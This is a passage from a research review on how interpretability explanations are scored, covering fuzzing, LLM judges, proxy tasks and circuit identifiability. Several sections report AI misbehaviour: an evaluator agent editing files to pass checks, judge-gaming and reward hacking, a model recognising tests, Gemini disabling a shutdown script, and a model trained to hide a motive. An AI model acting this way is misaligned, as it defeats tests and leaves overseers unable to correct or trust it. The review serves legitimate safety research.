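| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | No |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Inverse AUROC | 53% | 100% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
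| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |

This is a problem for contrastive scores because detection and fuzzing usually report balanced accuracy or AUROC, and both metrics fail the extra-labels test. As in the French-city example, when a concept is rare, doubling the number of positive labels flips only a tiny share of the negatives, so the score hardly changes.

Clarity and responsiveness have the opposite weakness. They are rescaled versions of inverse AUROC, which uses the activation to predict the concept instead of the reverse and fails the missing-labels test. The metric behind purity passed on real units but narrowly failed on the idealized ones.

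Oikarinen and colleagues recommend the five metrics that passed, though they regard passing as necessary but not sufficient. Correlation also did best at picking out the right explanation for neurons with known functions. The researchers have some doubts about cosine similarity, because adding a constant to a neuron's activations can greatly change the score.

Correlation passes because it penalizes very broad descriptions heavily, even though it penalized "the word stop" only lightly. If a feature is rare and either on or off, and the description covers all its activations, the correlation is roughly the square root of the description's precision. "European places" is right once in 20 times, so it scores only 0.22, compared with 0.77 for "the word stop".

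That severity depends on how researchers choose the texts. OpenAI's simulation scores used a mixture of top-activating and random texts, and correlation failed the extra-labels test on a sample of that kind. Switching metrics doesn't solve the problem for detection either. On 50 positives and 50 random negatives, "European places" would usually have a perfect F1 as well. A uniform sample would reveal the mistake, but it would need about 10,000 texts for every positive. Researchers can find the same mistake with far fewer texts by using hard negatives, although these don't show how common it is in ordinary text.

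Oikarinen and colleagues suggest another compromise, which *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* had already used. It estimates precision on generated texts and recall on natural ones, then combines the two as F1. This would penalize both "Paris" and "European places", as long as the generator also writes about European places outside France.

### Passing the test without the description

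A scorer can sometimes infer the answer from how a test is built. Neuronpedia, an online library of features, stores results from fuzzing tests. Chen examined 500 GPT-2 small features and found that most of the active texts were extracts centred on the most strongly activating token. Correctly marked texts therefore nearly always had the middle token marked, while incorrectly marked ones almost never did.

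A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. A second rule, which only counts the marks and depends less on the reconstruction, reached 0.969.

The language models didn't appear to be using the middle-token cue, though there were few examples to check. In a separate test with simulation scores, Chen didn't find that the cue changed which features ranked highest. A scorer trained on extracts with this cue is more likely to use it. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from a description and an extract, and a version that never received a description scored 83% as high. If a search trained its scorer this way, the scores could be high even when the descriptions contributed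 little.

Chen recommends reporting, beside every score, the score of the best rule that ignores the description. The marks on negatives should also follow the same pattern as those on positives. Another flaw in EleutherAI's current software is that 10 of the 50 active test texts for each feature were also used to write the feature's description.

Even without such cues, the scores are noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated detection tests with different random texts from the same corpus. The ten highest-scoring features in one run overlapped with those in another about as much as they would by chance. Fuzzing was unreliable even when they only reworded the descriptions. Its reliability was 0.24 for one model and 0.27 for the other, compared with 0.82 and 0.93 for detection, where 1 means that all the variation comes from stable differences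 between features. A search among many descriptions could therefore easily pick one that scored well by chance.

More careful investigation doesn't necessarily raise the scores. In the LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2*, an agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model only matched EleutherAI's much simpler method. Human experts scored lower than both, even though some of the simpler method's descriptions were factually wrong. The experts may have written worse descriptions, or the scores may not measure what experts look for.

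### Features of an untrained network

Even if the descriptions are accurate and the negatives are well chosen, the features could still reflect little of what the network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests this with SAEs trained on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions had the weights from before training. Others had random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, with or without the original token embeddings.

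As a control, they also ran the trained models on meaningless input, replacing each token's vector with new random noise every time the token occurred. They then had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE and complete the fuzzing test.

For the largest model, the AUROCs of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control's was near chance. The trained versions had a clearer advantage in the smaller models. Reconstruction measures were also often similar between trained and random versions.

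The result shows that a high average fuzzing score isn't evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. But the descriptions may still be correct. A random network carries information about which token it received, so one of its features may be active only on the word "the", and an accurate description of that feature deserves a high score. Harder negatives wouldn't remove this problem, because the description is already precise.

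The result also doesn't show that SAEs find the same features in trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of zero, while one spread evenly over eight tokens has three bits. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't show the same increase.

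Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same tests on a randomized model to show how much of a score depends on training. They also want measures of how abstract a feature is. Entropy is only a rough proxy for abstractness and would make a poor objective by itself, since the noise control also had high entropy. A search that maximized entropy could select features that respond to many unrelated tokens.

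## The case for a learned judge

Contrastive scores test claims about when a feature is active. An explanation of a circuit also makes other kinds of claim, for example that a head copies the name of whoever isn't giving the drink, or that it depends on earlier heads to avoid the repeated name. Two good explanations of the same head may differ in wording and level of detail, so no simple formula can grade them. Supporters of learned judges would have a language model grade them, because it can read an explanation alongside the evidence as a human reviewer would.

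Detection and simulation scoring also use language models, but only to make predictions, which researchers then compare with the network's real activations. With a judge, the model's opinion is the score. How much that opinion is worth depends largely on what the judge can consult:

- an explanation that people have already published;
- the text that the network was reading;
- the code and data behind the explanation, so that the judge can rerun the experiments.

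Judges that consult the text are the easiest to check, because people can do the same task. Some language models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and *RouterInterp* (2026) uses a judge to test explanations of what each expert specialises in. On 150 examples from 25 experts, the judge agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. A judge of this kind also produced the plausibility grades for natural language autoencoders, but it can't test whether a claim that fits the text is also right about the activation.

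### Comparing with human explanations

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tested the use of published explanations in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of a known circuit and 20 prompts, and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent could read attention patterns, patch activations and use the logit lens, which converts a component's output into the tokens it favours. In each round it interpreted the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose more experiments, often on prompts it had written. For example, it tested whether one head in the IOI circuit responds only to people with a sentence about a company sending a proposal to a client. Claude then grouped the components that seemed to have the same role.

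The six circuits came from earlier papers. Two perform the IOI task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The others complete date ranges (Greater-Than), complete acronyms, recall the colour of an object in a list, and track which object is in which box. Each circuit has between 8 and 64 components, which the original researchers had sorted into two to seven roles. The judge, GPT-5, read each of the agent's descriptions and picked the published role that fitted it best. The main score was the share of components for which GPT-5 picked the correct role.

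The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component it analysed. Its scores were fairly high, though rarely perfect. But a much simpler system did about as well overall. It gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments, and Claude wrote its description in a single pass.

The extra experiments may have added little, or may have added details that the score ignores. The judge only has to match a description to the nearest role on a short list, so a description can get full marks even if it includes claims that nobody has checked. In one run, the agent wrote that head 9.9 of the IOI circuit promotes the person who isn't acting, which matches the published role of a name mover. It added that the head doesn't work for companies, and that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense". A judge can't assess either addition from the published role. In the Greater-Than circuit, the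 list has only two roles, one for all the heads and one for all the MLP layers, so an agent can tell them apart by component type.

The published explanations are not always right either. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. That is probably far more often than chance, and the head might behave differently on IOI sentences, so the label isn't plainly false. But an agent that described the head more accurately could lose marks.

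The box-tracking circuit has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its discoverers described 40 heads as fetching the correct object. One of these heads attended most to the correct object in 90% of 500 examples, while another did so in only 2%. A third head most strongly promoted a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of the examples.

### Memory and guesswork

A language model may also have been trained on the papers that supply the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads by layer and number, almost all of them correctly. GPT-5, the judge, also listed them but made more mistakes.

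This was hard to spot from the agent's work. Claude didn't mention that it recognised the task, and its answers contained mistakes even though it could recite the right ones. It also mostly avoided the paper's terminology, though one description from the single-pass system used the phrase "name mover".

Claude didn't need to remember a paper to do well. It said it didn't know the box-tracking circuit, but suggested that the model links each object to its box, finds the box in the question and copies the object. This is close to the published account, and also what most people would guess from reading the prompt.

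To find out how much the IOI results owed to memory, the researchers corrupted the evidence. They shuffled the results of each experiment and gave the systems a mixture:

(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

Accuracy hardly changed up to α = 0.7, then fell sharply for both the agent and the single-pass system. If Claude had only been looking up each head's number in memory, accuracy should have stayed high even at α = 1. The fall therefore shows that Claude was using the evidence, at least when it conflicted with what Claude remembered.

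The flat part is harder to interpret because the experiment can't separate two explanations. Memory may have filled the gaps, or the evidence may have survived the noise. Suppose a head gives Mary 80% of its attention. At α = 0.5, Mary keeps about 40%, and the shuffling moves the other 40% to a random word. Over ten sentences, the random word keeps changing while the right name always stands out, so a careful reader could still work out what the head does.

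### Answers that come from a program

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reduced the risk of memorised answers by using 84 small transformers that implement known programs. They worked out the roles of 163 components from the programs' code. Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower mark counted.

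One of the programs calculates the running fraction of x's. An agent described a head in this program's network as attending mainly to the x's and producing the fraction. The head does produce the fraction, but it attends equally to every earlier position and averages a signal that marks the x's. The description gets half credit, which seems fair, and it is hard to imagine a formula that would give the same score.

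The judges agreed well with people about final answers. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.75 for the roles of components and 0.86 for descriptions of the whole task. Agreement was lower (0.48) on whether a planned experiment would test the agent's hypothesis. Two human experts agreed with each other no better on that question (0.46), so the problem may lie more in the question than in the judges. Khan and colleagues left that question out of the benchmark's official scores.

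A search could exploit the gap this leaves. The researchers also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without telling it what steps to follow. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in 4 inferred the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model. It still described the overall task correctly 77% of the time, as often as an agent that had to test its hypotheses. It did worse on individual components, so rewarding correct descriptions of components would give a search more reason to run experiments.

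### Swapping weights between heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs neither a judge nor a published explanation. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it writes to the residual stream. If two heads do the same job, swapping either set between them should barely change the model's output.

They tried this for every pair of heads in a circuit, on 40 prompts. To measure the change in the output they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric relative of KL divergence. The distance between two heads is

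½ (√JSD after swapping where they attend + √JSD after swapping what they write)

They then used these distances to score the agent's groups of heads. If a is a head's average distance from the rest of its group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group, its silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A head at a distance of 0.1 from its own group and 0.4 from the nearest other group has a silhouette of 0.75. A negative silhouette means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average silhouette for the published groups, the two automated systems' groups and random groups. The last column gives the rank correlation between a grouping's silhouette and its agreement with the published groups.

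| Circuit | Published | Agent | Single pass | Random | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 | 0.38 |

The published groups beat random ones on every circuit, so the swaps evidently detect something that human researchers also noticed. But even the published groups score low, and on the coloured-objects circuit they do no better than the single-pass system.

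On Pythia-160M, the correlation with the published groups disappears (p = 0.81). One possible reason is that four of the seven published groups contain only one head. A head on its own has no distance to the rest of its group, so a silhouette can't show whether it belongs there.

The swap score would also be a poor objective by itself, because it depends only on the groups, not on their descriptions. An agent could call the name movers punctuation detectors and get the same score. A search could even score well by measuring the distances and grouping the heads accordingly, without explaining any of them. Backup heads are a problem here too, because if they compensate for a swap, two heads with different jobs may look interchangeable. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose between several runs of the same system.

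### Rerunning the experiments

A judge that sees only the final explanation can't check whether the experiments behind it worked. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator on Claude Code that reads a project's plan, code, data and report, then runs the code. It makes yes-or-no checks, such as whether the conclusions match the recorded results and whether the finding holds on a new example. A new instance of the model also repeats the work from the plan and code without seeing the report, so it can't copy the conclusions.

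The evaluator was tested on 30 interpretability projects. Agents produced 20 of them, half replicating known results and half investigating open questions, and human researchers published the other ten. One agent's report on the IOI task concluded that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another agent, working on acronyms, reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the evaluator got 0.72 when it followed the written plan. The results differed because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, which the human expert missed.

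Overall, the evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had identified, and 51 that they had not. Its verdicts matched theirs on more than 80% of the checks. Chance could account for much of that agreement, because about three-quarters of the checks were passes, and two graders who passed checks at random at that rate would agree about 63% of the time. The human experts were three of the researchers themselves, and only one assessed each project, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

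The comparison with weaker evaluators is more persuasive. When the evaluator could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45%, largely because the evaluator failed too many projects. Running the code helped it confirm sound work as well as catch mistakes.

The full evaluator, by contrast, tended to pass projects when a check was ambiguous. In some early runs it edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and required three separate runs to agree before a project could pass a check.

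Rerunning an experiment also can't show that it was the right experiment to run. In the toy model, every rerun would confirm that heads A and C are perfectly faithful without revealing that B is missing.

### Writing for the judge

The judges discussed so far grade finished work. A search demands more of a judge because it keeps whatever the judge scores highly, whether or not the score is deserved. The closest example in interpretability is Bazzani and Mossing's use of a fact-checker in training, which made false claims less common but descriptions vaguer.

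A clearer case of an optimiser learning a judge's preferred wording comes from legal document review. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a model that looks for problems in contracts. A judge compared the model's reasons with those of a human reviewer. The judge favoured certain terms, and the program learned to write instructions that made every reason begin with a standard preamble full of them. The share of reasons that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no more precise at finding problems. The figures are rough because they come from in-house systems with small test sets, but such a large increase is hard to dismiss.

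Controlled experiments, also outside interpretability, show the same pattern. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for answers that contain self-praise, and tracked the score with and without it. In six of eight settings, the biased score kept rising during training while the unbiased score levelled off or fell.

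Giving the judge a correct answer to compare with is not enough to prevent this. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the judge had the correct answer but kept accepting openings such as "Thought process:" with no reasoning after them, so the model under training ended up writing only those openings.

A judge may have many such flaws, and Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of them a model exploits first. They trained a small model on maths problems with a judge as its only source of reward. Before training, they multiplied how often the model produced each kind of empty answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the kind of answer with the highest product took over first. The kind the judge accepted most often took over first in only six.

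If the same holds for explanations, researchers need to test a judge on bad descriptions and also know which bad descriptions their explainer tends to write. An explainer that often writes vague descriptions will probably exploit a judge's tolerance for vagueness long before it produces a rarer kind of description that fools the judge every time.

Better instructions for the judge may not help much. Wahi rewrote one judge's instructions four times without improving its agreement with reference scores for code quality. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, though most of the reference scores came from another model.

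Wahi had more success with test cases that no system could pass without cheating. One such case, included by accident, exposed agents that had been reading the answers from stored files. These agents had scored 100%, but one scored 68.1% after losing access to the files. The shuffled evidence that Haklay and colleagues used could serve the same purpose in interpretability. At α = 1, the experiments contain almost no information about what a head does, so an agent that still describes the head's role correctly must have got the answer from somewhere else.

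## The case for scoring explanations by their use

An explanation can get a judge's approval or a high score from a formula without helping anyone. Some researchers therefore want to score a method by what people or programs can do with its explanations, such as find a fault planted in a model, predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, or change that behaviour as intended.

On this view, every other score is a proxy for understanding. Researchers expect a high FVE or fuzzing score to go with understanding, but the score doesn't test whether it does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the field to brain imaging in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number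 of places tested. Several kinds of interpretability methods have likewise produced plausible explanations of random networks. The paper proposes statistically testing each finding against explicit alternatives. A practical task provides a different kind of check, since an explanation of noise shouldn't help anyone complete it.

### Proxy tasks

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts from a "North Star", a goal that bears directly on making advanced AI go well. It then chooses a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince the researchers that they had made progress.

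Much of the argument comes from the team's work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. They measured progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. They found ways to raise that score, but they couldn't tell how much an improvement mattered or how small the error needed to be. They learned more by testing SAEs on tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs were more useful for discovering things nobody had been looking for, such as features that track whether a model can recall facts about someone. As a result, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

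Nanda and colleagues' main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This didn't require finding a circuit, and SAEs did no better than the simpler technique. Nanda and colleagues note that the direction might also have contained something related to misalignment, so subtracting it may have caused the misaligned behaviour instead of revealing it. They don't think this happened, but the rise to 8% is consistent with either explanation.

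A proxy task can also be a prediction, for example that a certain intervention will have a certain effect if the hypothesis is right. This definition is broad enough to include many ordinary ablation experiments, as long as the researchers make the prediction before running them.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change of direction in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus on breaking networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic science. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss problems. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions,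 and investigators need to find out why.

### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoder with an auditing game, in which researchers train a hidden motive into a model and an investigator tries to find it.

The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of them and conceal why.

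The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the original game. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use the autoencoder, an SAE or a search of the training data. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the target knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon, so noticing the chocolate wasn't enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until it matched their grades for 22 reports.

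| Training data the agent could search | Without the autoencoder | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% won | 12–15% won |
| Pretraining data only | Search alone did well | No benefit |
| All training data | Worse than with pretraining data only | Better than without the autoencoder |

The percentages come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work. SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias. In an earlier version of the game, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the fictional documents and failed with one that wasn't, so the successful SAE may have worked mostly by helping agents search for incriminating text. This time the researchers trained both tools on generic data, though the autoencoder began as a copy of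 the target model, so its weights contained some information from the documents.

The results also depended on where the agents chose to look. Given only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Given all the data, they mostly searched the later training stages, apparently because they expected misalignment to start there.

The autoencoder's advantage when there was no data to search is impressive, but the researchers had trained it on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer yielded references to specific biases but not to reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Even with the right layer, at least 85% of audits without training data failed. The autoencoder mainly helped agents connect an odd behaviour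 they had already noticed to its cause, and it didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

### Do interpretable features steer better?

If interpretability scores predicted usefulness, a search could optimize them and skip the resource-intensive tasks. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do on 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five kinds of SAE and six levels of sparsity.

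For interpretability, they used the share of correct answers on a detection test. For usefulness, they tried to steer the model by adding a feature's direction v to the activation x while the model wrote:

x + α m v

Here m is a scale for the feature, such as its highest activation, and α is the steering strength. They tested 100 features per SAE on ten instructions, using half of the instructions to choose the best of six strengths and the other half for the final score. A judge gave each text 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

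3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

so a text with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A text that gets 0 on any of the three counts scores 0, however good it is otherwise.

Wang and colleagues then compared the SAEs in pairs using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the more interpretable SAE always steers better, −1 if it always steers worse and 0 if there is no tendency either way. They found a τ of 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. Among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, τ was 0.54. It was slightly but not significantly negative among those with 520 or more.

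The researchers suspected that many features can't steer at all, so they looked for the ones that can. They amplified each feature and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Choosing the features that caused large changes improved steering by an average of 52.5% over the best existing selection method, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. But at this stage they seem to have compared interpretability with each SAE's gain from selection rather than its final steering score. An SAE that already steered well may have had less to gain, so the second result is weaker evidence than the first.

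There are two other reasons to be cautious about the low correlation. Plain accuracy performed poorly in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests of metrics, so a better interpretability score might predict steering more accurately. Steering is also only one use for features. A feature that records what the model has just read could be easy to describe and valuable to an auditor but have little influence on what the model writes next.

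Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar gap between objective and use. They took the Opus 4.6 verbalizer at four points in its training and retrained each version to answer questions about activations. Every version beat a model without verbalizer training, but more reinforcement learning didn't consistently help, and the warm start sometimes did better than later versions. Training a model to reproduce the text just before an activation takes less compute and often worked as well.

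### Success without a mechanism

A tool can pass a practical test without revealing any mechanism. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They regard this as a success and advise researchers to try the simplest method first. The result served their purposes, but it would be useless to someone choosing between two circuits.

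Even a task that requires knowledge of the components may require knowing only some of them. In the toy model, suppose the task is to make the network answer "John". Ablating A or B alone isn't enough, but ablating both lowers the logit difference from 3 to −1. A search scored on this task therefore has to find the backup that faithfulness missed, but it can ignore C. If the task is to make the network more confident of "Mary", ablating C is enough, and the search can ignore A and B. A search scored on both tasks would need to find all three heads.

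*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that in practice researchers pursue the task score at the expense of understanding. It considers the natural language autoencoder a failure at both usefulness and understanding, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and a description meant for monitoring a model's reasoning may contain invented reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The audits make it hard to call the tool useless, but they support the narrower complaint that a tool can be useful without providing understanding.

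### Rare and expensive successes

Suppose a search has to choose between two versions of a tool, one that wins 12% of its audits and one that wins 15%. By the standard formula, it would need about 2,000 audits of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. ACDC has to decide on every edge, so it couldn't run thousands of audits for each.

A failed audit also gives little guidance on what to change. The descriptions may have been wrong, or the agent may have ignored them or read them at the wrong token. The autoencoder takes a lot of compute to run, since it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

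The steering test is one of the less demanding tasks. It needs only a few dozen short texts per feature, which makes it practical for comparing finished SAEs. However, its score comes from a judge, which a search could learn to exploit.

### When the task stops standing for the goal

Nanda and colleagues warn that a search can overfit to a proxy task. In their example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a top score on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a broadly favourable review of their proposal, calls this the main risk, because a proxy task becomes more likely to drift from its goal the more people optimize for it.

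Auditing games have a related weakness. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers, points out that the invented documents make the cause of the misalignment easier to find than it would be if the misalignment came from many scattered influences. A tool that finds a single documented motive well may be worse at finding one that nobody wrote down.

Real uses often have no answer key. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test, they couldn't know what it believed, so they checked whether the signs became more or less common as expected. Descriptions mentioned testing more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and tended to mention it less when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Anthropic reports such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in fewer than 1% of real conversations.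 The comparison is informative, but the researchers caution that the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

Some critics think choosing tasks in advance is a mistake. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their discoveries would be used. Nanda and colleagues accept that this may be true of the most important breakthroughs and want part of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven work. They still recommend stopping after a fixed period, often two weeks, to look for a task on which the new insight makes a difference.

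### Use as validation

Most of these objections are weaker when the task is used only for validation after the search. A validation test has to compare only a few finished explanations or tools, so it can be slow and expensive. For example, by the same formula as before, detecting the difference between winning 13% and 3% of audits takes only about 110 audits on each side. The search also cannot fit the quirks of a task it never sees.

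Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey works roughly this way, exploring freely and using objective tasks as a final check, but not finding them much help along the way. In an example from their own research, an SAE led them to a direction that affected whether a model said it didn't know an answer. They note that there are many ways to find such a direction deliberately, some of which would amount to cheating. Their result was interesting because the search had made no reference to refusing to answer.

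The audits of the natural language autoencoder largely meet the same condition, because its training rewarded reconstruction, not success at auditing. The choice of layer is the main exception. If developers tried several layers and kept the one that led to the most successful audits, they would need to test the tool on a new model with a different hidden motive to find out how good it was.

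## Does a perfect score identify one mechanism?

In the toy model, the circuits {A, C} and {B, C} both reproduce the full model's output exactly, so a search for faithfulness can't choose between them, however many prompts it uses. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if enough data would narrow it down to a single value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to interpretability, calling an explanation identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria. If several explanations get a perfect score, the one a search returns depends on something other than the evidence, such as the order in which it tested the edges.

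### Counting every explanation of a small network

The most direct way to find out whether an explanation is unique is to check every alternative, which is possible only in a very small network. Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

They looked for explanations in two ways. The first started from the network. They ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and kept those that made no errors. They then looked for readings of each circuit, which assign every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits its activations.

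Starting from an algorithm, they looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. One way to compute XOR is

(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

so a candidate explanation might be that a certain pair of neurons holds the value of "x OR y". To test this, a researcher pastes in the two neurons' activations from one input, the source, while the network runs on another, the base. IIA is the share of base–source pairs on which the network's output then matches the algorithm's after the same swap.

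Suppose the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0). The swap changes "x OR y" from 0 to 1 and leaves "x AND y" at 0, so the algorithm's output changes from 0 to 1, and the network's should too. The four possible inputs give 16 base-source pairs, and an IIA of 1 means the outputs match on all of them.

| What might be unique | What they found in the XOR network |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits with zero error |
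| The reading of a circuit | 536 readings per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Both of the algorithms they tested had an IIA of 1 |
| The algorithm's location | 159 perfect alignments for the two algorithms |

In another XOR network, they tried all 56 formulas up to a certain depth, and four had perfect alignments.

Some of the readings hardly differ, so their number is less alarming than it looks. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, and the first two differ only in what the output neuron computes from its two input neurons, p and q. In one reading it computes NOT p, and in the other it computes (NOT p) AND q. These gates give different outputs only when p and q are both 0, which never happens when the network runs normally. A researcher could make it happen by taking p's value from a run on one input and q's value from a run on another, and the result might show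 which reading is better. The alignments are harder to dismiss because they have already passed a test of this kind.

Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but didn't make explanations unique. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

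### Alternatives in language models

One counterexample is enough to show that a circuit isn't unique, so there is no need to check every circuit in GPT-2 small, which has far too many. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a search that runs repeatedly on the IOI task, with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier results. It found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that share only 96 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence. The search also found a circuit of only three edges, and it could still find another good circuit when any one of those edges was excluded.

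The paper concludes that each circuit is one valid version of a mechanism that the network implements in many partly redundant ways, but its own results leave some doubt. When the researchers removed the smaller circuit, the rest of the network chose the right name only 46% of the time, although it still contained 93% of the larger circuit's edges. If the intact network ran both circuits side by side, the larger one should have taken over. The 96 shared edges may be crucial, or the larger circuit may work only when zero ablation turns off edges that would otherwise interfere with it. The test is also easier than matching the full model's output, since a circuit only has to rank Mary above John.

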